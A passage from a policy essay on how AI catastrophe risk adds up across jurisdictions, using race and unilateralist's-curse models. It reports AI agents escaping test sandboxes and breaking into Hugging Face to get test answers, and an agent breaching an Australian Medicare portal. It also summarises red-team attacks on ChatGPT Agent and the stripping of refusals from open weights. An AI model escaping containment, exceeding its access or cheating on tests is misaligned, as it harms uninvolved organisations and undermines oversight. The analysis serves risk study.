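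Frontier AI activity is currently concentrated in two jurisdictions, and many others have very little. A country with no AI rules and no frontier developers adds almost nothing to the chance of a catastrophe, but it could still matter if developers moved there or if someone there misused a model developed abroad.

### What happens as capability spreads

Belfield lists several developments that would undermine his case for concentrating on a few companies. Extra computing power might stop producing better models, or it might be too hard to supply enough electricity to one site. Better algorithms might cut the computing power a given capability requires, and developers might learn to train a model across scattered sites.

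There is already some evidence that better methods reduce the need for size. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) says that OLMo 3.1 Think 32B matches xAI's Grok 4 on several benchmarks with almost 90 times fewer parameters. The report attributes this to careful selection and cleaning of the training data. Those benchmarks measure only part of a model's ability, so the result doesn't show that a small laboratory can reach the frontier.

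But a small laboratory may not need to reach the frontier to build a dangerous system, because the frontier keeps advancing while the level of capability at which a system could cause a catastrophe may stay the same. Stanford HAI estimates that the world's AI computing capacity has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022. If that pace holds for two more years, a country with 1% of the world's capacity will then have as much as a country with 11% has now. More developers could therefore become able to build a dangerous system even if only a few can build frontier AI.

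Many groups would be willing to build advanced AI. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* cites a 2020 survey that found 72 projects in 37 countries aiming at artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's. Several of the people running them dismissed safety concerns, though few of the projects could have paid for a frontier training run. If three countries each carry a 1% yearly risk, the chance of a catastrophe in a given year is 3%. If all 37 do, it is 31%. With all 37, halving the risk in any one country lowers the total by less than half a percentage point.

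The weakest-link picture can also become more accurate as more jurisdictions build AI. As with costs in Varian's model, a larger group is more likely to include an extreme case, and one very careless jurisdiction may then account for most of the danger. Under the product formula, more builders always means more total risk, but whether most of it comes from one of them depends on how much they differ.

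### The unilateralist's curse

The number of actors matters even when none of them is careless. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider actors who all want what is best for everyone and can each act alone. In one of their examples, any of twenty nations could cool the planet by spraying sulphate particles into the atmosphere. Nineteen decide against it, but one judges it worthwhile and cools the planet for all of them.

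In their model, the step has a true value V, which nobody knows. Each actor's estimate is V plus a random error, and the actor goes ahead if the estimate is above zero. If V is negative, each actor has some chance p of wrongly thinking it positive. With N actors making independent errors, the chance that at least one of them goes ahead is:

1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

If five actors each have an independent 10% chance of wrongly deciding to proceed, there is a 41% chance that at least one will. Whether a catastrophe follows depends on what the decision was about.

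Bostrom and colleagues also model errors as normally distributed. If the step is harmful by as much as a typical error (one standard deviation), a lone actor wrongly proceeds 16% of the time. The chance that at least one actor proceeds is about 50% with four actors and 97% with twenty.

Because all the actors are equally careful, nobody can tell in advance which one will act. It will be the one whose error happens to be largest, although afterwards it will look reckless. Concentrating on the laxest jurisdiction therefore does little to counter the unilateralist's curse. In the 10% example, halving one actor's error rate lowers the chance of a wrong decision from 41% to 38%, and removing an actor altogether lowers it to 34%. Halving everyone's error rate lowers it to 23%.

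Bostrom and colleagues propose that actors in this position hold back more than they would on their own judgement alone. If they can communicate, they can pool their information or agree to abide by a majority vote. If five actors each have an independent 10% chance of error, a majority would wrongly choose to proceed less than 1% of the time. If they can't communicate, each can set a higher threshold for acting. In one version of the model, two actors should each proceed only if their estimate exceeds 0.54 standard deviations, and four actors only if it exceeds 1.

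Scientists can also defer to the group by obeying national law, but this fails across borders. The nations then become the actors, and the one that judges a step most favourably will be the first to allow it. The unilateralist's curse also works in reverse when an agreement needs unanimous consent, because one state's mistake can block it. If each of five states independently has a 10% chance of wrongly refusing a treaty that would benefit everyone, the treaty has a 41% chance of failing.

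The main objection to this advice comes from history. Bostrom and colleagues admit that much of what people now regard as progress began with mavericks whose contemporaries disapproved. They discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War although most people with access to them presumably thought he shouldn't. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, an online essay, builds its case on this admission. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that earlier societies may have been so hostile to independent action that the curse pushed them towards the right amount of it.

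Neither side's evidence applies easily to AI catastrophes. The historical record can include only mistakes that left survivors, so a good average outcome in the past is weak evidence about steps that might be impossible to undo. But many decisions about AI can be undone, and a jurisdiction that waited for majority approval before trying anything new would lose benefits.

### What a race does to safety

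The unilateralist's curse assumes that actors are public-spirited, which companies and states competing for a prize are not. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models the case where each team wants to be first.

In their model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI succeeds, 1 − e if a rival's does, and 0 if there is a disaster. Enmity, e, ranges from 0, where a team doesn't mind whose AI succeeds, to 1, where it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

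Take the simplest case, where no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. All choose the same safety level and each has a 1/n chance of winning. A team that trims its safety by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and each win that it takes from a rival is worth s × e. The price is an extra chance ε of disaster, which the team bears only if it wins, so on average it costs ε/n. Setting the gain equal to the cost gives:

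s = μ/(en)

If the formula gives more than 1, the teams choose complete safety. Otherwise, safety falls as the number of teams rises. With more rivals, a team is less likely to win, so it has less to lose from taking a risk that matters only if the team wins.

Armstrong and colleagues also solve the model for teams that know their own capability but not their rivals', and for teams that know every team's capability. The table uses their formulas with μ set at 1, which means that abandoning all precautions helps a team as much as the largest possible lead in capability.

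| What each team knows | Risk with 2 teams, e = 1 | Risk with 5 teams, e = 1 | Risk with 2 teams, e = 0.5 | Risk with 5 teams, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 80% | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own | 67% | 83% | 56% | 72% |
| Everyone's | 67% | 83% | 42% | 67% |

Going from two teams to five raises the risk in every row, and less enmity lowers it. Extra teams lower the risk in only one case, when teams know only their own capability and capability matters much more than corner-cutting. At e = 0.5 and μ = 6, the risk is 0.5% with five teams and 2.1% with two. Only weak teams cut corners in this case, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams.

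The model assumes that all teams have the same enmity towards one another and draw their capabilities from the same range. It also assumes that the race happens once, that safety always slows a team down, and that no government intervenes. Only the winner's AI can do harm, so the model doesn't cover several developers running dangerous systems at the same time, as they do today. The percentages depend on these simplifications and are not estimates of real risk.

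With a single winner assumed, and with teams knowing only their own capability, the most capable team takes the most care and always wins. The world therefore gets the highest safety level that any team chose, as it would with a best-shot good rather than a weakest-link one. The risk with five hostile teams is still 83%. The laxest team never builds anything, but it raises the risk by competing, because each extra rival gives the leader a reason to be less careful.

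Some recent work supports parts of this picture. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that human players in a simplified race developed less safely when they fell behind, which fits the prediction that weaker teams take more risks. In a working paper described by the University of Chicago's Harris School of Public Policy, Dziuda and co-authors favour limiting the number of competitors. They find that restricting computing power can backfire, since a developer with ample resources can spend on both safety and capability.

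In other models, rivals are more likely to restrain themselves. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two firms that continuously choose how fast to advance. Once the more advanced firm's capability passes a safe level, both risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. Equally advanced firms both pause if they are only slightly past the safe level, because each has its own future profits to protect, but both race if they are far past it. The more advanced firm determines the danger, so restraint by one firm does little unless the other also holds back, and the weakest-link rule therefore applies to their speed.

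Models of AI races differ on whether teams are safer when they know each other's capabilities. Armstrong and colleagues find that teams are safest when they know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) reviews an earlier two-firm model of pacing in which hidden capabilities make it harder for the firms to keep to a slow pace. The results probably differ because the models allow different numbers of moves. When the race has a single move, a team that learns a rival is close behind can only respond by cutting corners, but in a longer race it can also wait, provided it can see that the rival is waiting too.

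### Failures with a common cause

The product formula assumes that jurisdictions fail independently, which is doubtful for AI. Blomquist and colleagues point out that researchers have usually shared their safety techniques openly, so an advance in one place influences practice across the field. Mistakes can spread the same way. If every developer relies on the same test for dangerous behaviour, they will all miss any behaviour that the test fails to detect.

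Suppose three jurisdictions each have a 4% yearly risk of catastrophe, all of it from one flawed method that they share. Either the method fails everywhere or it fails nowhere, so the yearly chance of a catastrophe is 4%, rather than the 11.5% it would be if the failures were independent. If each jurisdiction's risk stays the same, a common cause lowers the chance of at least one failure in a given year, because the failures happen together.

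Most cases would lie between these extremes. Let c be the yearly risk from a shared flaw and r₁, r₂ and so on the risks peculiar to each jurisdiction. The formula becomes:

P(no catastrophe) = (1 − c)(1 − r₁)(1 − r₂) … (1 − rₙ)

If c, the risk from a flaw shared by all three jurisdictions, is 3% and each jurisdiction adds 1% of its own, the total risk is 5.9%. Halving one jurisdiction's own risk lowers the total to 5.4%. Correcting the shared flaw lowers it to 3.0%, and a single research group could find the correction for everyone. The problem therefore resembles a best-shot one more closely when the jurisdictions have more in common.

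Common causes of failure are harmful where one jurisdiction's safeguards are supposed to catch another's mistakes. If two regulators test the same models and each misses 10% of the dangerous ones, 1% will get past both if the tests are independent, but 10% will if they are identical. With identical tests, the regulators' agreement is falsely reassuring because the second test adds no information.

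The same applies to the vote that Bostrom and colleagues recommend. With five actors who each have a 10% chance of wrongly deciding to proceed, the chance of a wrong decision is:

| How they decide | Errors are independent | Errors are identical |
|---|---|---|
| Each acts on its own judgement | 41% | 10% |
| All follow a majority vote | 0.9% | 10% |

Shared errors remove the curse and the benefit of the cure together.

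If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, every builder of superintelligence will fail from a common cause. Someone who gives their view a 10% chance of being right, and thinks superintelligence is safe otherwise, should put the risk at 10% whether there is one builder or five, so stopping four of the five would not reduce it. If each builder instead had an independent 10% risk, stopping four would cut the total risk from 41% to 10%.

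## How does a failure in one jurisdiction reach the others?

The product formula counts a catastrophe in any jurisdiction as a catastrophe for all of them. That is right only if the harm crosses borders and the countries it reaches can't keep it out. Economists call the effect of one jurisdiction's rules or failures on another a spillover, and AI can cause spillovers in at least five ways. An AI system can act abroad over the internet. People in one country can misuse a model that a company in another country runs. A developer can publish a model, somebody can steal or copy one, and progress in one country can push developers elsewhere to take fewer precautions.

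*Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (Tran, 2026) calls an AI harm cross-border if its impacts, scale or causal chain extends beyond one state. Even harm to a single person can qualify. One of Tran's examples is an Australian mayor who considered suing the American company OpenAI because its chatbot ChatGPT had falsely linked him to a bribery scandal.

Brooks's landowner escaped the danger from his neighbour's low dyke by walling off his own land, and a country may be able to protect itself in a similar way. Suppose three foreign jurisdictions each have a 4% yearly chance of a failure that could harm a fourth country (the figures are invented). With no defences, the fourth country faces a yearly risk of 11.5%. If its defences stop half of these failures, the risk falls to 5.9%, the same as if all three foreign jurisdictions had halved their own risks. But these defences protect only the country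 that builds them, and only against failures that arrive by the routes they block.

### An agent acting over the internet

An AI agent carries out tasks by taking actions, such as opening web pages and running programs, instead of only answering questions. When an agent acts abroad, only internet traffic crosses the border, which arrives in a fraction of a second and looks much like any other traffic.

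The clearest case so far is the breach of a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's universal health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* traces it through almost 100 pages of official emails and text messages. On 19 June 2026 (18 June in the United States), an internal OpenAI agent researching medical spending tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then broke into the Medicare portal, run by a different agency, Services Australia, and retrieved both public and non-public files.

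The agent ran on an unreleased model that OpenAI was evaluating, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). An American company's system had therefore breached an Australian government agency before the model was released. OpenAI told Information Age, for its article *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, that the agent had reached aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and that its review had found no evidence of access to patient records.

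| Event | Date in Australia, 2026 | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| The agent retrieves non-public files | 19 June | 0 |
| OpenAI has recorded the incident internally | 12 August | 54 |
| OpenAI emails Services Australia | 10 September | 83 |
| Services Australia notices the email | 11 September | 84 |
| Services Australia confirms the weakness and takes the portal offline | 15 September | 88 |
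| The Prime Minister's office learns of the breach | 19 September | 92 |

The agent got in before dawn on a single morning, and OpenAI's warning came 83 days later. OpenAI found the incident only by going back over old records, then waited to gather more facts before emailing an inbox meant for tip-offs from the public. At a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on 6 October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised for the delay. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that he also agreed Australia might never have discovered the breach without the company's email.

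Australia could have stopped this agent without any help from the United States, because the weakness was in an ageing Australian system. But a government runs many websites, and an intruder needs only one with a flaw. This agent failed at one public body and succeeded at another. A country's defence against this kind of intrusion is therefore itself a weakest-link good, only as strong as the defences of the agency that has maintained its computers worst. The Australian Government's *Policy Advisory* on frontier AI warns its agencies that old systems and known flaws are becoming more dangerous. Kwon, too, suggested that Australian organisations should spend more on protecting their websites. This is sensible advice, since criminals can use agents as well, but it shifts part of the cost of an American developer's mistakes to those affected by them.

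Developers can shorten the delay by monitoring their agents while the agents work. Kwon told the hearing that OpenAI had begun monitoring models in real time during tests. According to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*, this let the company tell New South Wales about a later hack within 48 hours.

At the time of the breach, OpenAI could decide for itself whether to tell Australia. The Express Tribune's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* (2026) reports that both OpenAI and its American rival Anthropic acknowledged this to the Australian parliament and said they would welcome a legal duty to report. On 10 November, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese promised to introduce such a duty. Under the plan described in Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), a new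 regulator could penalise companies that don't report incidents quickly or that refuse independent checks of their models. The government will also consider making it a crime for a developer to fail to take reasonable steps to prevent a model from doing harm.

A law of this kind can bind a company that wants customers or data centres in Australia, but it has much less power over a developer with no business there. Tran notes that even modest cross-border claims run into disputes about which country's courts should hear them and which country's law should apply. The negligence rule in Varian's model needed a court with authority over every party, and harm that spreads by this route can quickly move beyond a court's authority.

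### Other failures during testing

The Medicare breach became known because of a more serious one. In July 2026, OpenAI was measuring how well some of its models could hack, with safeguards deliberately reduced. OpenAI (2026) says the models escaped an isolated test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company whose website hosts AI models and data, to get the test answers. Hugging Face's security team detected and stopped the intrusion.

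Both companies are American, so this breach did not have to cross a national border. It still mattered abroad because it prompted OpenAI to search its records for similar behaviour, and by October the company had notified more than 100 organisations around the world. MeriTalk's *OpenAI Notifies Dozens of Third Parties About ‘Misaligned’ AI Model Activity* reports that governments and universities were among them, partly because models that do research often go to official sources. OpenAI described the Hugging Face breach as the most severe case it had found.

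On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its own models had broken into three organisations during wrongly configured tests, some of them as early as April. The cause matters more here than where the organisations were, because a flawed test environment can let an agent reach systems in any country. Anthropic later told the Australian hearing that it had looked for breaches of Australian government systems and found none.

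Governments that run tests can make the same kind of mistake. OpenAI has described separate incidents in which its models went beyond the intended boundaries of tests run by outside bodies. One of those bodies was the UK government's AI Security Institute, which exists to assess how dangerous such systems are.

### Misuse from another country

A user in one country can use a model hosted in a second country to help attack a third. The requests travel as fast as an agent's traffic, but the developer has a chance to intervene because every request passes through its computers.

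In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a group had used its model Claude in an espionage campaign against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The group broke into a few of them. Anthropic attributed the campaign to the Chinese state and estimated that Claude had done 80–90% of the work. The developer was in the United States, the targets were in several countries, and the users, if the attribution is correct, worked for China. Anthropic did not offer Claude in China, so its regional restrictions had failed to keep this group out.

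Anthropic noticed the activity in September 2025 and closed the accounts, which none of the target countries could have done. They could secure their own computers or ask the United States to require better monitoring, but otherwise they depended on how closely an American company watched its customers. Some security researchers complained that Anthropic had published too little for anyone else to verify its report, a weakness of any arrangement in which only the developer can see what happened.

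Australia's cyber security agency says AI is helping criminals and state-backed hackers work at a greater scale than before. The agency issued more than 4,400 warnings of possible malicious activity in a year, up 80%, according to The Straits Times' *Australia warns of ‘unprecedented’ AI threat*. The increase doesn't measure AI misuse, because the warnings cover hacking of every kind.

### Publication of a model's weights

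When a developer publishes a model's weights (its trained parameters), people in any country can download the model within hours, and nobody can recall the copies. A developer that finds a dangerous flaw in a model hosted only on its own servers can fix the flaw for every user at once or switch the model off. Once the weights are published, the developer can fix only its own copy, and it can't see how other people use theirs or cut off their access. Users can also retrain the model to answer requests it originally refused.

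As a hypothetical example, suppose that 200 groups around the world want to do serious harm with a model, and that each has a 0.1% chance of succeeding in a given year. The chance that at least one group succeeds that year is 18%. If the model stays on the developer's servers and monitoring there stops nine attempts in ten, the chance falls to 2%.

One developer can expose every jurisdiction to a dangerous model by publishing it. If nine developers keep their models private and a tenth publishes one that is just as capable, everyone has access to it. Restraint over publication is therefore closer to a strict weakest-link problem than most parts of AI safety are. It is also subject to the unilateralist's curse, because even among careful developers, the one that most underestimates the danger will publish first.

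The receiving country can do little. It can order websites to remove the model file, but private copies will survive, and an attacker can run one abroad and reach the country over the internet. It can also regulate companies that use the model on its territory. In Tran's example, a South-East Asian company builds a medical chatbot on an American open-weight model. If the chatbot gives out false health information, local courts may hold the company responsible, but it is unsettled whether the American developer bears any responsibility.

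Kenneth Rogoff, a Harvard economist and former chief economist of the International Monetary Fund, warns in The Korea Times that terrorists and rogue states will sooner or later try to use open models to develop biological weapons. He adds that Chinese developers have increasingly chosen to publish their models, while American companies mostly keep theirs closed. Open-weight models have tended to trail the best closed ones, which gives defenders some time to prepare. Defenders can also use open models themselves, as Hugging Face did on its own systems when it was containing OpenAI's agents. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, took the incident as proof that AI safety requires open collaboration and broad access. Whether publication helps attackers or defenders more probably depends on the kind of harm, because a population takes much longer to acquire immunity to a new disease than a company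 takes to repair a software flaw, which can be done in days.

### Theft and copying

Someone who steals a model's weights gets the same file that an open release would provide. The developer may not notice the theft, and the thief can remove any safeguards. But fewer people end up with the model than after an open release, because a thief has reasons not to share it. The only real barrier to theft is the developer's own security, and a third country later harmed by the stolen model has no say in that security.

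Copying a model through its outputs is slower. A developer sends a rival's model a very large number of questions and trains its own model on the answers, a technique called distillation. In January 2025, OpenAI told the Financial Times that it had evidence that DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, had done this with OpenAI's models. The copy acquires some of the original's abilities but may not acquire its refusals, and it doesn't come with the original developer's monitoring. The original developer can limit suspicious accounts, but they are hard to identify because the questions resemble ordinary use. The copier still needs enough computing power to train a model.

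Theft and copying spread the danger beyond the countries where frontier models are developed. A country that could not train a dangerous model might still be able to run a stolen one. An American developer with excellent safety practices but poor security could therefore create more risk than its safety practices suggest.

American companies argue that regulation would let China overtake them. Rogoff replies that if China can eventually imitate or steal every American breakthrough, racing will never produce a lasting lead, and the two countries will keep building more powerful systems. His argument depends on that condition. He says that China has repeatedly copied American advances, but he doesn't estimate how long copying takes, and a lead of a year or two might be worth a good deal to the company or government that holds it.

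### Competitive pressure

The last route is news that a foreign rival is catching up, which can do harm even if no software crosses a border. In the simplest version of Armstrong and colleagues' race model, with μ again at 1 and enmity at 0.5, two teams choose complete safety. If a third team enters from another country, all three cut their safety level to 0.67, and the risk of disaster in the model rises from zero to 33%.

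A country can block this route more completely than any of the others, because its government can hold its own developers to a standard whatever happens abroad. Those developers may then fall behind or move abroad, and Rogoff thinks neither the United States nor China is willing to accept that risk. The pressure also acts more slowly than an agent does, over the months in which companies decide how long to test a model before releasing it.

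### Where the failures came from

| Case | Developer | System | Victim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare portal, June 2026 | OpenAI, United States | Unreleased model under evaluation | Australian government agency |
| Hugging Face, July 2026 | OpenAI, United States | Models in a hacking test, with safeguards reduced | American company |
| Three breaches that Anthropic disclosed in July 2026 | Anthropic, United States | Models in wrongly configured tests | Three organisations |
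| Espionage campaign, reported November 2025 | Anthropic, United States | Commercial product that outsiders misused | About 30 targets in several countries |

All four cases involve leading developers, and none began with a developer in a country without AI rules. A search for the world's laxest jurisdiction would have missed them all. This pattern would be expected if danger depends on the amount of activity as well as on how lax the rules are, since these two companies run far more agents than almost anyone else.

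However, these cases can't show that lax jurisdictions are harmless, because they were reported by companies that looked for them. In the week before the Australian hearing, OpenAI said it was spending more than $500,000 a day to have its models search about 50 petabytes of records. A developer that kept no records, or never checked them, would have no cases to report.

It is also debatable whether the United States counts as strict. Fortune (2026) reported in September that no American legislation required OpenAI to disclose such incidents. The European Union's AI Act gives developers of the most powerful general-purpose models 15 days to report a serious incident, and two days for the worst. After OpenAI agents took over pages of a German-language wiki, the European Commission confirmed that the company had sent it a report, but would not say when.

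A lax jurisdiction has weak rules or doesn't enforce them. A lax developer takes less care than its competitors, wherever it is based. A lax moment is a lapse by a developer that is normally careful, such as running a test with the safeguards off and a gap in the containment. The incident at the British institute looks like a lax moment. The Hugging Face breach is harder to classify. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI had failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. Because that lapse lasted for weeks, it may point to a lax developer rather than a lax moment.

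Short periods without safeguards can account for most of a careful developer's risk. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a developer has a 0.001% risk of a serious failure on each of 360 ordinary days a year and a 1% risk on each of the five days when it tests a model without safeguards. Its total risk for the year is 5.2%, and the five test days alone would make it 4.9%. A regulator who inspected the developer on an ordinary day would find almost nothing wrong. Raising the standard of the laxest country would not reduce the risk on those five days, but a rule on how to contain tests would.

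### How far the evidence goes

None of these incidents was a catastrophe, and Albanese called the direct effects of the Medicare breach minor. The cases show that an AI system can cross a border without anyone telling it to, and that the country it enters may not find out for months. It remains an inference that the same route could carry a harm too large for any country to contain.

The chance of a catastrophe depends heavily on the fraction of minor breaches that turn into one. If that fraction were one in a thousand, the chance of at least one catastrophe from 100 breaches would be 9.5%. If it were one in a million, the chance would be 0.01%. Both fractions are invented, and no one can tell from a list of minor breaches which is closer to the truth.

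Two writers argued in Breakthrough Journal in November 2026 that people have read far too much into the incidents. They say they have no special expertise in AI but long experience with exaggerated environmental fears. According to them, every prominent case of a model acting against its developer's intentions occurred during training, in settings designed to test the model's limits. The agents that attacked Hugging Face used tactics that training had rewarded, many of them known to human hackers for decades, and OpenAI had switched off the safeguards it uses in its products. The writers compare these tests to flights that push a prototype aircraft until something breaks. They see no clear evidence of such dangerous behaviour in commercial models with reasonable safeguards, and they worry more about people deliberately misusing AI.

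Their description fits the Hugging Face breach well but the Medicare breach less well. The Medicare agent also lacked the usual public safeguards, but its task was to research medical spending, which is the kind of work that companies sell agents to do. The comparison with test flights is also incomplete, because a prototype that breaks up is supposed to come down on the test range, while these agents damaged or entered the property of people who had not agreed to any test, in at least one case on another continent.

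Rogoff accepts that the Hugging Face test was unrepresentative and did no serious harm, but he is alarmed that AI could turn a seemingly minor human error into a much larger one. He doesn't say how likely that is, so he doesn't answer the sceptics' main objection. However, their reassurance about commercial models holds only while the safeguards are in place, and anyone who has downloaded or stolen a model's weights can remove those safeguards.

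## How far does one jurisdiction's safety work protect everyone?

When researchers publish a way to make AI systems safer, developers in every country can use it. Similarly, if one government tests a model and finds that it can break into company networks, other governments can read the report instead of repeating the test. Safety knowledge therefore looks like a best-shot good, and Blomquist and colleagues put technical breakthroughs in that class. One capable jurisdiction could do the research for everybody and, like A in Varian's model, might gain enough to pay for it alone.

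The best-shot rule fits finished research better than research in progress, since nobody knows in advance which group will succeed. If three groups each have an independent 30% chance (an invented figure) of solving a problem, the chance that at least one solves it is 66%, so the second and third groups are worth funding even though the world needs only one solution.

### Testing models from other countries

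A country can supply this knowledge without hosting the developer. The UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tests how well American and Chinese models can hack, among other things. It gives them short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program, and simulated networks to attack. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was among the strongest models the institute had tested and the second to complete one of its simulated attacks from start to finish. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had already done unusually well, so UK AISI inferred that the jump in hacking ability extended beyond one company's models. Hospitals and banks in any country can use that warning, but they have to fix their own systems.

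Testing protects people more directly when the developer repairs what the testers find. In 2025, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) examined ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that carries out tasks for users, and found two new security flaws. According to CyberScoop, OpenAI's engineers at first thought other defences made the flaws useless to an attacker. The researchers then combined the flaws with a known technique, which corrupts the background information an agent relies on, and took over another user's agent in about half their attempts. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day, according to BrainAI Pro's *OpenAI partners with US CAISI and UK AISI to strengthen AI safety and security* (2025).

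From May 2025, UK AISI looked for ways around the safeguards meant to stop ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 from helping people misuse biology. OpenAI gave it unreleased prototypes and describes the work as ongoing rather than a check before a single launch. UK AISI also works with Anthropic.

These repairs needed no treaty or foreign regulator. OpenAI runs its models on its own servers, so it can correct them for a user in Nairobi as quickly as for one in New York. However, much of the public account comes from OpenAI, which has an interest in showing that voluntary cooperation works. Testers in a voluntary partnership also see only what the company agrees to show them. The incident at UK AISI that OpenAI disclosed shows that testing can itself be dangerous.

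### Shared tools and joint tests

UK AISI publishes its software for testing AI models, Inspect, as open source, so other institutes can repeat a test without writing their own program. In November 2024, an international network of government AI institutes ran a pilot test using both Inspect and a second platform, Moonshot. One purpose, according to Singapore's AI safety institute, was to discuss how to make such tools work together. *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2025) describes a second test, in February 2025, of how well models follow safety rules in different languages.

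The third and largest test, in July 2025, covered AI agents. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* explains how the institutes divided the work. Singapore led a group that gave two models about 1,500 tasks in nine languages to see whether the models would leak sensitive information or assist fraud. In English, they behaved safely about 40% of the time. The best rate in any language was about 57% for one model and 35% for the other. Rates reached up to 99% in an earlier test of ordinary conversation, but that test used different models and subjects, so the comparison only suggests that agents are harder to make safe.

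The institutes also tried using AI models as judges, and asked people who knew the languages to check the verdicts. One AI judge disagreed with the human reviewers 23% of the time and the other 28%. In most languages, the AI judges were more lenient than the humans. If every institute had used the same AI judge without checking it, its errors would have affected all their results.

In a separate set of hacking tests, the British, European Union and Australian teams found faults in the simulated computers on 13–40% of the tasks that the models failed, and these faults may have caused some of the failures. The institutes had expected such problems, and their main aim was to learn how to test agents rather than to rate the two models.

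Joint testing of this sort is closer to total-effort than to best-shot, because each institute fills a gap that the others leave. Tests in English, however good, can't show how a model behaves in Kiswahili or Telugu. Duplication would waste money if joint testing were a pure best-shot good, but here it can guard against a mistake that one team could make without noticing. In 2026, the Singaporean and South Korean institutes agreed on what to test but built two test environments separately, to see whether the findings would depend on who built the environment.

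UK AISI's list of participants in the third test includes neither the United States nor China, where most frontier development takes place. Developers in those countries can read the results but have no obligation to act on them.

### Adoption times research

A published method protects nobody until somebody applies it. Let K be the quality of the best research anywhere, from 0 (useless) to 1 (perfect), and let aᵢ be the share of it that jurisdiction i puts into practice. Protection in that jurisdiction is K × aᵢ. If the laxest place determines how safe everyone is, the world's protection is:

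X = max(k₁, k₂, …, kₙ) × min(a₁, a₂, …, aₙ)

The first part is a best-shot rule for research, and the second is a weakest-link rule for adoption. In an invented example, the best research scores 0.9 and three jurisdictions adopt 100%, 80% and 30% of it.

| Change | Protection in the strictest jurisdiction | Protection in the middle one | Protection in the laxest |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90 | 0.72 | 0.27 |
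| Research becomes perfect | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.30 |
| The laxest raises its adoption to 0.5 | 0.90 | 0.72 | 0.45 |

Perfecting the research adds only 0.03 in the laxest jurisdiction, which adopts just 30% of the findings. Raising its adoption to 50% adds 0.18, six times as much.

If research is poor, improving it protects people more than spreading its results. With K at 0.1, raising the lowest adoption rate from 0.3 to 0.5 lifts protection from 0.03 to 0.05, while raising K by the same 0.2 lifts it to 0.09. If equal increases in either take the same resources, research deserves priority as long as K is below the lowest adoption rate. Yudkowsky and Soares in effect put K close to zero for superintelligence, so on their view, spreading today's safety methods to every country would achieve very little.

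The formula also overstates the case for adoption if the jurisdictions' risks add up. Suppose that each of the three would have a 10% yearly risk of causing a catastrophe without protection, and that protection removes a proportionate share of that risk. The yearly chance of a catastrophe somewhere is 10.8%. Perfect research lowers it to 8.9%, and better adoption in the laxest jurisdiction lowers it to 9.1%. Research does slightly more good because it helps all three. If the unprotected risk is 10% in the laxest jurisdiction but only 1% in each of the others, the combined risk starts at 7.7%. Perfect research lowers it to 7.2%, and better adoption lowers it to 5.9%. Whether to prioritize research or adoption therefore depends on where the dangerous work happens, as well as on how much good research already exists.

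In practice, developers adopt safety techniques unevenly. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the second *International AI Safety Report*, find that almost all developers of the most advanced models use adversarial training, which exposes a model to hostile inputs so that it learns to resist them. Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, has so far had little use in AI products. The same is true of formal verification, which Blomquist and colleagues offered as an example of a best-shot breakthrough. Bengio and colleagues warn that the existence of an effective safeguard doesn't ensure safety, because developers differ in whether and how they apply it.

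UK AISI and CAISI found a clear case of low adoption of safety measures when they jointly tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The Decoder reports that the model helped the testers develop exploits (programs that take advantage of software flaws) and carry out hacking operations without refusing. Developers elsewhere have for years trained their models to refuse such requests. But refusals might not have achieved much in this case, since Kimi K3 is an open-weight model and anyone who downloads it can try to train them away.

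How a developer distributes its model therefore affects adoption as much as national rules do, because a correction to an open-weight model reaches only the users who choose to install it. Some methods avoid this problem by changing what the model learns. Bengio and colleagues cite research in which removing harmful material from the training data was ten times as effective against later tampering as defences added after training. But the developer has to do this before release, and it may also remove useful abilities.

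### Safety research that rivals keep to themselves

So far, knowledge about AI safety has been available to anyone who wants it. States and companies may withhold some of it, because work that makes a model safer can also make it more capable. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training steers the model towards the kind they prefer. The technique improved both safety and performance.

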